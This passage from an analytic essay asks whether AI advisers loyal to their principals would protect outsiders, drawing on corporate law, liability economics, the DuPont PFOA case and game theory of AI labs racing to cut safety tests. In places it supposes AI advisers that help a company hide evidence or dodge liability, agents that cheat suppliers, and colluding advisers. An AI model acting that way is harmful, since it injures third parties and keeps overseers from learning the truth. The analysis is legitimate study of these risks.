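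McRitchie appealed to shareholders' financial interests, not to the directors' altruism. He argued that sensible investors own shares in many companies, so their returns follow the whole economy. Institutional investors, which are broadly diversified, held 75 percent of Meta's publicly traded Class A shares. If Meta earned an extra dollar by doing two dollars of damage to other companies, these investors could lose more on their other shares than they gained on Meta's. Directors who owed loyalty to shareholders would then have to take that damage into account.

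In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, the judge, Laster (2024), dismissed the case because directors under Delaware law owe their duties to the corporation and to its shareholders as investors in that corporation, regardless of the effect on the shareholders' other investments. He pointed to earlier merger disputes in which the courts never asked whether shareholders also owned shares in the other company. Delaware courts also treat a director's large shareholding as a reason to trust her, but on McRitchie's theory it would be a conflict of interest, because it would tempt her to favour Meta over the wider economy.

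Laster wrote that shareholders entrust their capital to a company and not "their hopes and dreams". On this view, the directors' duty of loyalty does not cover a shareholder's moral wishes or her other investments. A shareholder in an AI company may be terrified of dangerous AI, but the directors' duty to her concerns the value of her shares.

He also drew on work by two law professors, Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock, who warn that companies run for diversified investors could harm the public in a different way. Two competitors with the same owners might both produce less and charge more, which would benefit the owners at their customers' expense. But investors who own shares in two rival AI companies may not care which launches first, and could prefer both to finish their tests. The duty McRitchie wanted might therefore have favoured both more cautious testing and higher prices.

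Laster accepted that harm to outsiders is a serious concern, but thought regulation a better remedy than corporate law. He said directors can and should consider effects on society that bear on the company's long-term value, but can't knowingly break the law for profit. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) finds the result unsurprising, but cautions that the opinion's broad wording casts doubt on what boards may choose to do about such harm.

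A company's founders can also change its directors' duties through its charter. Laster drafted example clauses, including one that would confine a company to businesses that don't profit at the expense of the economy as a whole. Delaware also lets a company become a *public benefit corporation*, whose directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. If the AI company has taken this form, harm to the public matters even if it never hurts the company.

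It is reasonable to assume by default that an ordinary company has no interest in avoiding harm to outsiders for its own sake, but this is false for some other principals. The assumption is least convincing for individuals, many of whom don't want to profit by hurting strangers. An adviser that makes it about them treats them as more selfish than they are.

Some attempts to count harm to outsiders as part of an individual's own interest fail. A trustee might argue that selling shares in a polluting company benefits the beneficiary because she too would enjoy a cleaner environment. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff answer that selling a few shares is unlikely to change what the company does, and that buying solar panels for her house would benefit her more. This is a good answer to a claim about what benefits her, but it doesn't apply if she would rather earn less than own the shares, even if selling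 them changes nothing.

Delaware's 2018 changes to its trust law let a trustee consider beneficiaries' personal values. But an adviser can easily mistake its own values for the client's, and an AI system that has talked to her for ten minutes has little evidence of what she values. It would usually do better to tell her who will be hurt and ask whether that changes her mind.

### Telling the principal whom a plan will hurt

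An adviser can have reason to mention a harm it may not weigh, contrary to the argument's last premise. A buyer's agent must mention that the cellar floods even if flooding wouldn't bother him, because his duty of candour depends on what matters to the buyer. Harm to other people can matter to a principal too.

Trust law sets a demanding standard for a beneficiary's consent to an act by the trustee that would otherwise be disloyal. As Schanzenbach and Sitkoff explain, her consent binds her only if she knew her rights and all the material facts and implications that the trustee knew or should have known. An adviser that wants to give weight to the public's safety for its own sake should therefore tell the client so. A company that hires an adviser knowing it is cautious in this way comes much closer to authorising that caution than one that finds out afterwards.

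The rule about consent doesn't require every loyal adviser to tell its principal about harm to outsiders, and none of the three cases settled whether it must. The argument for such a duty is that the adviser often doesn't know whether the principal cares about that harm. If it stays silent, it has in effect decided that she doesn't. A sentence about the people at risk takes her very little time to read, and she can ignore it.

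The duty would be weaker for some principals. A private pension trustee must pursue financial benefits, so harm to strangers is relevant to her investment decisions only if it affects returns. A client may have said that she doesn't want to hear about such harm. In the delegation case, the only warning anyone reads about rejected applicants may be the one a manager sees before the AI agents start work and reject thousands of people. To be useful, that warning would have to describe the whole pattern of rejections, including what kinds of good applicants the agents are likely to miss.

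Candour also restricts an adviser that wants to protect outsiders. Suppose it believes an early launch would be profitable but dangerous, and it tells the head of the company that the launch would lose money. It has deceived its principal, like a trustee who disguises a social aim as a financial forecast. It should give its honest estimate of the profit and say separately who might be hurt and how badly.

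Telling the head of the company about the missing tests may not be enough, particularly if she wants her bonus and would prefer that the board not hear about them. An adviser loyal to the company has good reason to make sure the board finds out, at least if the adviser can reach the board.

### The three months of testing

An adviser that only follows instructions would look first at what the board has decided. If the board's policy is to release nothing until the tests are complete, the adviser should tell the head of the company that she can't cut them without the board's approval. Laster notes that an officer's duty of obedience may require her to comply with a board's decision even if she would have chosen differently. If the board has ordered a launch before the rival's, the adviser would favour cutting the tests. If the board has said nothing about either, the adviser can't settle the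 matter by following instructions.

An adviser acting for the company's good would weigh the value of launching first against what a faulty model might cost the company. Under *McRitchie*, it needn't count losses on shareholders' other investments. It could recommend cutting the tests even if it expected the public to lose far more than the company gained.

The advice that follows from the company's considered wishes might depend on its charter. In a public benefit corporation, an adviser that left out the people at risk would be giving the directors an incomplete account of their duties. In an ordinary company, the directors can't treat the public's safety as an end in itself, even if they founded the company because they were afraid of dangerous AI. They can keep the tests if they believe a reputation for safety will make the company more valuable over time. Courts are reluctant to second-guess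 business decisions by directors who have no conflict of interest, so the board probably wouldn't have to prove that belief correct.

A loyal adviser can tell the board that the early launch would probably earn more this year, that many of the people most at risk will never be customers, and that the directors may keep the tests if they honestly think this serves the company in the long run. If the directors understand the danger and still choose a lawful early launch, a duty of loyalty to the company gives the adviser no further reason to object.

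## When harm to others comes back to the principal

The directors might reconsider the early launch if lawsuits, lost customers or retaliation over a dangerous model would cost the company more than the launch would earn. Loyal advice would then favour restraint even if the principal cared nothing for outsiders. The effect of loyal advice on outsiders therefore depends on how much of the harm comes back to the principal.

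### The exposure condition

Let *b* be what the principal gains from an act, and let *H* be the total expected harm to everyone, including the principal. "Expected" means weighted by probability, so a one in ten chance of harm worth 5,000 counts as 500. A share *s* of *H* falls on the principal directly, such as damage to a company's own computers when its model malfunctions. The rest falls on outsiders, but liability, retaliation and lost reputation make the principal pay a share *k* of it. A purely loyal adviser favours the act when:

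b > (s + (1 − s)k)H

The part in brackets is the principal's *exposure*, the share of the total harm that the principal ends up bearing. If exposure were 1, the principal would bear all the harm, and a loyal adviser would give the same advice as one that counted everyone's losses equally.

In the testing case, suppose that cutting the three months of tests would gain the company $100 million, that the expected harm is $500 million, and that 5 percent of the harm falls on the company directly. If outsiders can never make the company pay, *k* is 0 and the launch has an expected cost to the company of only $25 million. The loyal adviser recommends it, even though the expected harm is five times the gain. If the company would have to pay for a fifth of the harm to outsiders, *k* is 0.2, its exposure rises to 0.24 and its expected cost to $120 million, so the adviser recommends finishing the tests.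 The recommendation changes when *k* reaches about 0.16.

Loyal advice can therefore protect the public even if the company pays for only part of the harm. In this example, about a sixth of the outsiders' losses would be enough. But a bigger prize raises the threshold, and companies race hardest when they expect a large prize. If launching first were worth 300, *k* would have to reach about 0.58.

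The adviser should also measure the gain against the best alternative. Suppose the company could earn 80 and harm nobody by releasing the model to a small group of supervised customers while the tests continue. The full launch then adds only 20, which is less than the 25 of harm that falls on the company directly. The loyal adviser recommends the limited release even if *k* is 0. An adviser that looks hard for such options can therefore protect outsiders even if it acts only in its principal's interest.

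### Loyal advisers and advisers with something to sell

Suppose that in the delegation case the company would lose some control over its purchasing and hiring, and that the resulting mistakes would cost it 50 and cost suppliers and job applicants 200. Assume for now that these outsiders can't recover any of their losses.

If the AI agents would save the company 30, the company would still end up 20 worse off, so a loyal adviser would recommend against them. An adviser whose maker sells the agents might recommend them anyway, because the maker earns its fee whether or not the company benefits. A duty of loyalty that corrected this advice would spare the company a loss of 20 and outsiders a loss of 200.

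If the agents would save 80, the company gains 30 overall and both advisers recommend them. The outsiders still lose 200. The loyal adviser would change its answer only if the company had to pay more than 30 of that loss, which means a *k* above 0.15.

Some conflicts of interest make an adviser more cautious. If the adviser in the testing case came from a firm that sells safety tests, the firm would profit from advice to finish the tests. With *k* at 0, a duty of loyalty would require the adviser to recommend the early launch instead, and the public would be worse off. A loyal adviser counts all the costs that reach the principal and no others, so replacing a conflicted adviser with a loyal one can help or hurt outsiders.

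### How principals come to pay for their agents' wrongs

Employers pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. H2O's *Tort Liability* (2024), a chapter of an open casebook, lists other situations in which agency law makes principals pay. A principal is liable for a tort (a civil wrong such as negligence or fraud) that she authorised or later ratified. If a pizzeria sends a driver out in an ice storm knowing that he drives terribly, it is liable for damage to any car he hits. A principal is also liable if she was careless in choosing, training or supervising the agent. If a shop presents a man as its salesman and he lies about what a bicycle is made of, the shop is liable for the fraud.

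These rules give principals a selfish reason to avoid harming strangers. A pizzeria that will have to pay for the damaged car may prefer to wait until the roads are clear, and a loyal manager should point this out.

The rules on contracts have a similar effect. Desai and Riedl explain that if principals could keep their agents' profitable deals and disown the bad ones, they could push costs onto other people, and nobody could rely on an agent's word. When Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could get a discount, the airline tried to disown the statement, arguing that it wasn't liable for what its agents or representatives said. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument.

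A human agent remains liable for his own torts, so an injured stranger can usually sue both the agent and the principal. If the agent is an AI system, the stranger can recover only from the user, the developer or some other company.

The user may also avoid liability. An employer isn't liable for what an employee does on a "frolic", an independent course of action that doesn't serve the employer. *Acting with AI* (2026) connects this doctrine, along with strict product liability, to what it calls "autonomous drift" by AI agents. If a court decided that a company's AI purchasing agent was on a frolic when it cheated a supplier, the supplier might have to sue the developer instead of the company. The company would then face less liability, and a loyal adviser would have less reason to warn it against delegating to the agent.

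Fraud and some other torts also require intent, which software may not have. The scholars Gervais and Nay, as summarised by the law firm Jones Walker, reply that courts infer intent from conduct and already attribute it to corporations, which have no minds. Their argument would keep the company liable, but courts have had little chance to test it. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) describes applying principal-agent law to AI systems as still in its early days. An adviser can therefore only roughly estimate *k* in the delegation case. The testing case is simpler because the company itself decides to cut the tests, so an injured person could sue it for its own negligence.

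### Harm that nobody traces in time

Liability rules apply only when somebody has committed a legal wrong, so suppliers who lose money to hard but lawful bargaining have no claim. Even a serious wrong may cost the principal little if nobody discovers it for decades.

From 1951 to 2013, DuPont used the chemical PFOA to make Teflon and released PFOA into the air, ground and water around a plant in West Virginia. In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, Shapira and Zingales (2026) used internal documents to reconstruct a decision DuPont made in 1984. By then the company knew that PFOA was toxic, built up in human blood and had reached local tap water. Its executives could stop using the chemical, keep using it but install an incinerator to reduce emissions, or carry on as before. The legal and medical departments favoured stopping. The heads of the business units decided to carry on without the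 incinerator, and the company more than doubled production.

The incinerator would have cost about $19 million in 1984 money, including decades of running costs. Shapira and Zingales put the harm at $369 million or more, counting only six diseases among the 70,000 people in the most exposed area and ignoring environmental damage. DuPont eventually faced fines, settlements and medical monitoring worth about $1.1 billion, but nearly all of this came between 2005 and 2017. Because money due decades later is worth much less, Shapira and Zingales value the total at about $100 million in 1984. Polluting was therefore cheaper than buying the incinerator if the executives put the chance of detection and punishment below 19 percent.

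The exposure condition gives the same result. The gain *b* is the $19 million saved, *H* is $369 million, and *s* is close to zero because the neighbours suffered nearly all the harm. The incinerator was worth buying only if DuPont expected to pay for more than about 5 percent of that harm. If punishment had been certain, DuPont would have paid for only about 27 percent of the harm, so a 19 percent chance of punishment puts its expected share at the threshold of about 5 percent.

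Shapira and Zingales can't know what odds of being caught the executives had in mind, but they think the figure was below 19 percent because catching the company took so much luck. The neighbours' lawyer usually defended chemical companies, and that experience helped him spot a single passing reference to PFOA in tens of thousands of documents. He also obtained emails that DuPont's staff hadn't realised were still on the company's servers. Other companies hid risks too. When the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) briefly let companies report chemical risks without full penalties in 1991, it received 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous fifteen years combined. DuPont is only one case, so it can't show how often pollution is profitable, but Shapira and Zingales chose it partly because a company with a good reputation to protect seemed unlikely to behave this way.

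The delay mattered as much as the luck. At the 9.8 percent interest rate that Shapira and Zingales use, a dollar due in 33 years is worth less than five cents today. If an AI model crashed hospital computers in its first week, its maker would soon face legal claims from the hospitals. If someone stole the model and used it to build a weapon fifteen years later, a loyal adviser today would give the eventual claims much less weight.

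The principal is also less likely to be sued when the harm is spread among many people. Each applicant whom the AI agents wrongly reject loses one chance at a job and may never learn that software made the decision. Few would find it worthwhile to sue, even if their combined losses were large.

Evidence from pollution cases suggests that reputational damage does little to make up for weak liability. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that companies lost market value after breaking environmental laws, but only about as much as their legal penalties. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) repeated the analysis with newer data and again found no significant reputational penalty on average. One likely reason is that a polluter's neighbours often aren't its customers. An AI company might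 lose more business if its model hurt its own users, but the rejected applicants in the delegation case were not potential customers.

### Principals that can't pay or can't be sued

A company can't pay out more than it owns, so a court can award damages that the injured people will never collect. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Suppose the expected harm of 500 in the testing case comes from a 1 percent chance of a disaster that does 50,000 of damage, and the company is worth 1,000. The disaster would bankrupt the company, but a 1 percent chance of losing 1,000 is an expected loss of only 10. No liability rule could raise that figure, and the early launch still gains 100, so the loyal adviser recommends it.

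If the disaster killed most of humanity, there might be no court left to sue in. A human principal would still count her own death as a loss, and a government would count the destruction of its country. An adviser loyal to a company would count the loss of the company, but couldn't give extra weight to the directors' lives for their own sake.

Evidence from Texas suggests that small firms do take risks they couldn't pay for. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied a state rule that required oil and gas drillers to insure against damage beyond their own assets. After the rule took effect in 2001, small drillers broke water protection rules noticeably less often, while large drillers hardly changed, according to *Risky business* (2019), the American Economic Association's summary of the study. Many small drillers cut production, and those with the worst records left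 the market. A loyal adviser must count the insurance premium because it is a certain cost today, even if any damage would come much later. Insurance would be less useful against a disaster large enough to bankrupt the insurer.

A large company can create the same problem by putting a dangerous business in a subsidiary, a separate company that it owns, because a parent usually doesn't have to pay its subsidiary's debts. In 1998, in *United States v. Bestfoods*, the Supreme Court narrowed the circumstances in which a parent must pay to clean up an insolvent subsidiary's pollution. The decision made less difference in some parts of the country, where courts already followed a narrow rule.

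Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared plants in the two groups of regions. Over the next five years, plants in regions where parents gained protection increased their toxic ground pollution by 5 to 9 percent relative to the others. They also made 15 to 17 percent fewer changes to their production processes to prevent pollution. Output didn't detectably change, so the plants seem to have polluted more because they took fewer precautions. The increase was concentrated in subsidiaries in weaker financial health, where the parent's protection matters most. This is good evidence that companies respond to their exposure, and it is close to a direct test of what happens when *k* falls.

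The Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries* describes another study, which found that each extra layer of companies in a corporate group was associated with 39 percent more toxic emissions. That figure is harder to interpret because groups with dirtier businesses may have more reason to add layers.

A company can't always avoid liability by using a subsidiary. Van Loo (2020) argues in *The Revival of Respondeat Superior and Evolution of Gatekeeper Liability* that employers' liability remains strong and that many laws also require large companies to police their subsidiaries and contractors. An AI company that moved a risky model into a subsidiary might therefore still have to pay, particularly if it kept control of the model.

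Governments have a different kind of protection, because they often can't be sued without their consent. The United States has consented to suits over many torts, but not over policy decisions that involve discretion. If a government asks whether to rush an AI system into military service, its adviser will find little liability to consider. The main risks to the government would be harm at home, angry voters and the reactions of other states, which may have loyal advisers of their own.

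### Whether better advice would find more exposure

A defender of loyalty could reply that principals often overlook costs that will come back to them, and that a well-informed, far-sighted adviser would find those costs. Suppose the head of the AI company believes *k* is 0.05. She expects the early launch to cost the company about 49 and earn it 100. If the adviser can show that *k* is 0.2, the expected cost rises to 120 and she should finish the tests.

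DuPont's records offer some support for this reply. The memo of the 1984 meeting left out important findings about PFOA and recorded a consensus that the chemical was not a health hazard at low levels. An adviser that had read every laboratory report could have corrected the memo. Managers may also have personal reasons to ignore a risk. Akey and Appel found that the extra pollution came from firms whose executives' pay rewarded risk-taking. A loyal adviser should ignore that pay, just as it should ignore the bonus in the testing case.

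But a better estimate can also show that the principal has less to fear than it thought. If the head of the company believes that *k* is 0.2, she will plan to finish the tests. If the adviser correctly tells her that *k* is only 0.1, her estimate of the cost of launching early falls to about 73, and a loyal adviser would recommend cutting the tests.

DuPont might have received advice of that kind. People inside the company called PFOA its "number one legal issue", and the company's lawyers and medical staff wanted to stop using it. An adviser that calculated the odds of detection and discounted the eventual penalties could have told the business heads that continuing to use PFOA was probably the profitable choice, and Shapira and Zingales conclude that it may well have been. Foreseeing the 2017 settlement wouldn't have helped much, because the adviser would still have discounted each dollar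 of it to less than five cents.

An adviser can also find ways to reduce the principal's exposure without reducing the harm. A DuPont lawyer held workshops that taught employees how to avoid leaving a paper trail about PFOA's effects, and the company chose not to invest in further research on the chemical. Shapira and Zingales warn that heavier penalties may give companies more reason to suppress what they know. An AI adviser could suggest similar methods. Destroying evidence would often be illegal, so an adviser that stays within the law would refuse to help with it. What O'Keefe and co-authors call an AI henchman might not refuse. But a company can usually set up a thinly funded subsidiary lawfully, or decline to run a test that no law requires.

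If the three months of testing found a serious danger and the company launched anyway, the results could become evidence against it in court. A purely loyal adviser would have to count this as a reason to skip the tests. But a court might also treat skipping them as negligence, so the adviser would have to weigh the two legal risks. It would count the people the model might hurt only as possible claimants.

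## When rivals each have a loyal adviser

The adviser in the testing case has so far treated the rival's plans as fixed. But the rival may also be deciding whether to finish its tests, and it may have a loyal adviser too. The best advice to each company then depends on what the other is likely to do. Game theory, the mathematical study of such decisions, helps show when two loyal advisers would restrain their principals and when they would push both into a race.

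### Three games between two companies

Each company can *hold* (finish its three months of tests) or *race* (cut them). The table gives invented payoffs for three games. Higher numbers are better for the company and include any liability it expects to pay. Outsiders lose 5 for each company that races, but neither adviser counts that loss.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game | Joint-gain game | Outsiders' loss |
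|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold | 3 each | 4 each | 3 each | 0 |
| One races | racer 4, rival 0 | racer 3, rival 0 | racer 5, rival 2 | 5 |
| Both race | 1 each | 1 each | 4 each | 10 |

In the *prisoner's dilemma*, a company whose rival holds gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding. If the rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding. Racing is better in both cases, so both loyal advisers recommend it. Each company gets 1 when both could have had 3, and outsiders lose 10. Neither adviser has made a mistake, because a company that held alone would have got 0. More exposure would change the advice, since holding would be better whatever the rival did if each racer had to bear just over a fifth of the 5 that outsiders lose from its racing.

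The companies might also restrain each other if they expect to compete over many models. Suppose both advisers recommend holding until the other company races, and racing in every round after that. A company that breaks this truce gains 1 immediately and loses 2 in every later round. Let *δ*, the discount factor, be what a payoff of 1 in the next round is worth today. Keeping the truce is at least as good as breaking it when:

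3/(1 − δ) ≥ 4 + δ/(1 − δ)

This simplifies to δ ≥ 1/3. Two patient companies that release models every few months should easily meet that condition. But the discount factor also reflects the chance that there will be no next round. If the directors see a 70 percent chance that the next model will settle the race, δ can't exceed 0.3 and the truce fails. Secrecy also weakens the truce, because the threshold rises from 0.33 to about 0.58 if the rival needs two rounds to discover that the tests were cut.

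In the *assurance game*, a company that races alone gets only 3, perhaps because customers prefer to wait for the rival's fully tested model. Each company does best by matching its rival's choice. If *p* is the chance that the rival will hold, holding is worth 4*p* and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), so the loyal adviser recommends holding when *p* is above 50 percent.

Better information can therefore protect outsiders or endanger them. If the head of the company puts *p* at 40 percent and her adviser shows that it is 70 percent, she should finish the tests. But if she trusts the rival and her adviser correctly reports that *p* is only 40 percent, the loyal advice is to race.

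In the *joint-gain game*, both companies do better when both race than when both hold. This could happen if customers can't tell a tested model from an untested one and earlier launches bring in more of them. If the two advisers could write a binding agreement, they would agree to cut the tests. Cooperation between the companies therefore doesn't protect outsiders, who are the only ones who lose.

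### A model of a race to build AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety competing teams would give up to build a very powerful AI first. Each of *n* teams has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins the race. Its AI then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to every team. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is the teams' enmity. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

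Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that all have chosen the same *s*. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε/μ*. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth *se*, so the team gains *seε/μ*. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and its AI is now more dangerous if it does, which costs it *ε/n*. The gain and the cost balance when:

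s = μ/(en)

"Racing to the Precipice" models teams competing to build AI first. Each team chooses a safety level from 0, where its winning would certainly cause a disaster, to 1, where it would carry no risk. When no team knows its own or its rivals' capability, each chooses a safety level of *μ*/(*ne*), capped at 1. Here *μ* is the importance of capability relative to cutting safety, *n* is the number of teams, and *e* is their enmity, which equals 1 when a team considers a rival's win as bad as a disaster. If *μ* and *e* are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, it is 80 percent. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, it is zero.

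These teams already pursue their own interests perfectly, so giving each of them a loyal adviser would change nothing. Two of them accept a 50 percent chance of disaster even though every team would share in it, and that calculation doesn't yet include anyone outside the race.

Knowing more about capabilities makes this race more dangerous. In the same two-team example, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent, whether each team learns only its own capability or both capabilities are public. A team that learns it is weak cuts safety to catch up, and a leader that learns a rival is close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. The assurance game differs because the useful information there was about the rival's plans. An adviser may therefore calm the race by reporting a rival's decision to finish its tests, but speed it up by reporting the rival's latest capabilities.

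A loyal adviser could also question its principal's hostility toward a rival. The heads of two companies may each think the other's success would be a catastrophe. If their advisers showed them that it would be only half as bad as they thought, both would have reason to choose more safety. An adviser that found the rival even worse than its principal feared would give the principal reason to choose less safety.

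The percentages aren't forecasts, because Armstrong and colleagues assume a single race with one winner and equal enmity among all the teams. Real AI companies release one model after another, and the runner-up still has customers. These differences should make restraint easier, unless the companies believe that one particular advance will leave everyone else permanently behind.

### How AI companies see their own race

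In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support international work on tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally" (quoted in Business Standard, *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*). That sounds like a prisoner's dilemma, the term Axios used in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

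A comment from another signatory, John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, fits the assurance game better. He signed because he thought the statement would help establish "common knowledge" that companies may need ways to coordinate. Learning that a rival would like to slow down could push *p* above 50 percent in the assurance game, whereas in a single prisoner's dilemma it gives a company no reason to slow down itself. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google called deliberate pacing extremely difficult and potentially more harmful than helpful, but signed because he preferred having a plan to panicking.

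On September 12, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower progress. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps. The only one Anthropic committed to without waiting for others was giving independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have. The other two, limits agreed among companies in democratic countries and coordination between governments, depend on others. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

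Endorsements are weak evidence of what a company will do. If its rival holds, a company that secretly plans to race gets 4 instead of 1 in the prisoner's dilemma and 3 instead of 1 in the assurance game, so in both games it has a reason to praise restraint. The evaluators matter more because they could tell a rival whether the company is really doing its tests. Amodei describes them as the key to verifying any promise about pace.

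Anthropic then did slow down somewhat on its own. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that at the end of November the company announced it had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. It also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei wants a law that would make every company wait 60 to 90 days. A company that feared falling behind might well accept a much longer wait for everyone than it would accept alone.

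Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate and compares it to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog. But the six-week delay suggests that holding alone may have a better payoff than the 0 in the table. According to Parekh, Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent in early trading on the news. One morning's share price can't show that the delay was profitable, but it gives no sign that investors expected a large loss.

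In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) gives a reason why restraint might benefit a company. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. If a good reputation added more than 1 to the payoff of any company that held back, the prisoner's dilemma would disappear and loyal advisers would recommend finishing the tests.

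The same essay concedes that a leading company also speeds up the field. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Anthropic's safety standards are still too low to justify the extra speed. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected in September to leaving the pace to Amodei, whose company was then winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A limit that kept the companies in their current order would suit the leader, so a loyal adviser to that company could recommend it without caring about the public, though the public might still benefit.

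### Hiring an adviser as a promise to cooperate

Lawyers face a similar problem. Gilson and Mnookin (1994), in *Disputing Through Agents*, imagine two people in a dispute over $100. Each can hand over all relevant evidence or hide whatever hurts her case. If both hand everything over, they receive $50 each. If both hide evidence, each spends $15 uncovering some of what the other hid and ends up with $35. If only one hides evidence, she gets $70 and the other gets $15. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each person gets more by hiding evidence, whatever the other does.

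The two clients will probably never meet in court again, so neither has much reason to protect a reputation for honesty, but their lawyers will have other cases. A lawyer known for cooperating can charge higher fees, and she would lose them if she began hiding evidence whenever a client asked. A client who hires her is therefore making a promise to cooperate that the other side can believe.

The promise works under three conditions. Each client must see whom the other has hired before the case begins. A client whose opponent has hired a "gladiator" must be able to switch to a gladiator cheaply. Once the case is under way, changing lawyers must be expensive. Gilson and Mnookin think real lawsuits roughly meet these conditions. The plaintiff's lawyer is named on the first document, switching costs little at that point, and a client who fires her lawyer halfway through has to pay another one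 to learn the case.

Two AI companies could try the same thing by choosing advisers known for recommending full tests. An AI adviser that serves thousands of clients has a reputation to protect, and outside evaluators could check how it responds when a client asks for help with a rushed launch. The other conditions are harder to meet. A company needn't tell its rival which system it consults or what instructions it has given the system, and it may be able to switch systems in minutes. An AI company can also consult its own model, which it can retrain if it dislikes the advice.

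Gilson and Mnookin also warn that a client may persuade a cooperative lawyer to act against the other side. Suppose that a month before the launch, the company tells its cautious adviser to help it secretly cut the tests. If loyalty means following the client's latest instructions, the adviser should help, and the rival should never have trusted it. If loyalty means keeping to the plan the company chose when it hired the adviser, the adviser can refuse. A duty that lets a principal redirect its adviser at any time therefore makes it harder for the principal to credibly promise restraint, even when it would gain from making that promise.

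The Sedona Conference's *The Case for Cooperation*, written for American litigators, argues that cooperation doesn't conflict with zealous advocacy. That is true when a client needs the other side's cooperation in return, but less true when the client could cheat once without being caught.

Lawyers on opposing sides have a mixed record of cooperating. Gilson and Mnookin describe cooperation among some elite family lawyers in California, but also a widespread view that commercial litigators have become more aggressive. Marcus (2013), in *Cooperation and Litigation*, thinks American lawyers may be less cooperative than ever. Complicated cases make cooperation harder because one side can easily mistake an honest disagreement for cheating. Similarly, an AI company that sees its rival shorten a test may suspect cheating when the rival has found a faster method that is just as safe.

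Hiring advisers can itself become part of the competition between rivals. Ashenfelter, Bloom and Dahl (2013), in *Lawyers as Agents of the Devil in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, ask whether people hire lawyers partly to exploit opponents who have none, and partly for fear of being exploited themselves. Gilson and Mnookin cite research on workplace disputes in which awards were no different when both sides had lawyers than when neither did, so the help both sides paid for seems to have cancelled out. Two AI companies that each buy a better adviser could likewise end up in the same relative position, but with less time for testing.

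### When advisers cooperate against outsiders

Lawyers on opposite sides might also prolong a dispute together to earn more in fees. A duty of loyalty forbids this, since their clients pay for it. But it doesn't forbid advisers from cooperating in ways that benefit all their clients but harm outsiders. In the joint-gain game, the advisers might arrange for neither company to criticise the other's missing tests, so that both can launch early without alarming customers. In the delegation case, the purchasing agents of two large companies might agree not to outbid each other, which would lower the prices suppliers receive.

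Antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, gives outsiders some protection here, but it may also obstruct the agreements that would help them most. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent AI companies from coordinating a verified pause. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), Amodei's plan for coordination among companies would need an antitrust exemption from the US government.

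An article in Lawfare suggests that the Justice Department and the FTC could promise to judge good-faith safety research under the "rule of reason", which means a court weighs an agreement's effect on competition instead of condemning it automatically. This would help with shared research, but a joint delay is harder to judge. If two companies both wait three months, the public gets safer models if they use the time for tests, but if they do nothing, it gets the same models later and perhaps pays more for the old ones. Advisers loyal only to the companies would prefer whichever delay was more profitable, so an exemption would need to require the tests and let somebody check them.

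### Governments and retaliation

A government has little to fear from lawsuits, but it must fear retaliation from a rival state, which may speed up its own programme, impose sanctions, restrict exports or attack. A loyal adviser counts these as harms to its government, so the threat of retaliation can restrain a state much as liability restrains a company.

For outsiders who get hurt, retaliation is a poor substitute for damages, which compensate them if the wrongdoer can pay. Retaliation usually gives them nothing and may hurt more of them. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a company or state punishes a rival for racing by racing too. This raises outsiders' losses from 5 to 10 in every round, so the threat protects them only if nobody has to carry it out.

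It also protects only those who can make threats. If two powerful states race and an accident shuts down hospitals in a small neutral country, that country may be unable to punish either of them. Neither state's loyal adviser would then consider the country's losses unless its allies or trading partners react. Any legal duty that the racing states owe to the country's people would have to come from a source other than the advisers' duty of loyalty.

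Misreading a rival is another danger. In tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games, a player cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Gilson and Mnookin note that if the players misread each other often enough, they can fall into alternating retaliation even though both wanted to cooperate. States keep military AI secret, so an adviser who sees a rival's large new data centre may not know whether it is for weapons or weather forecasts.

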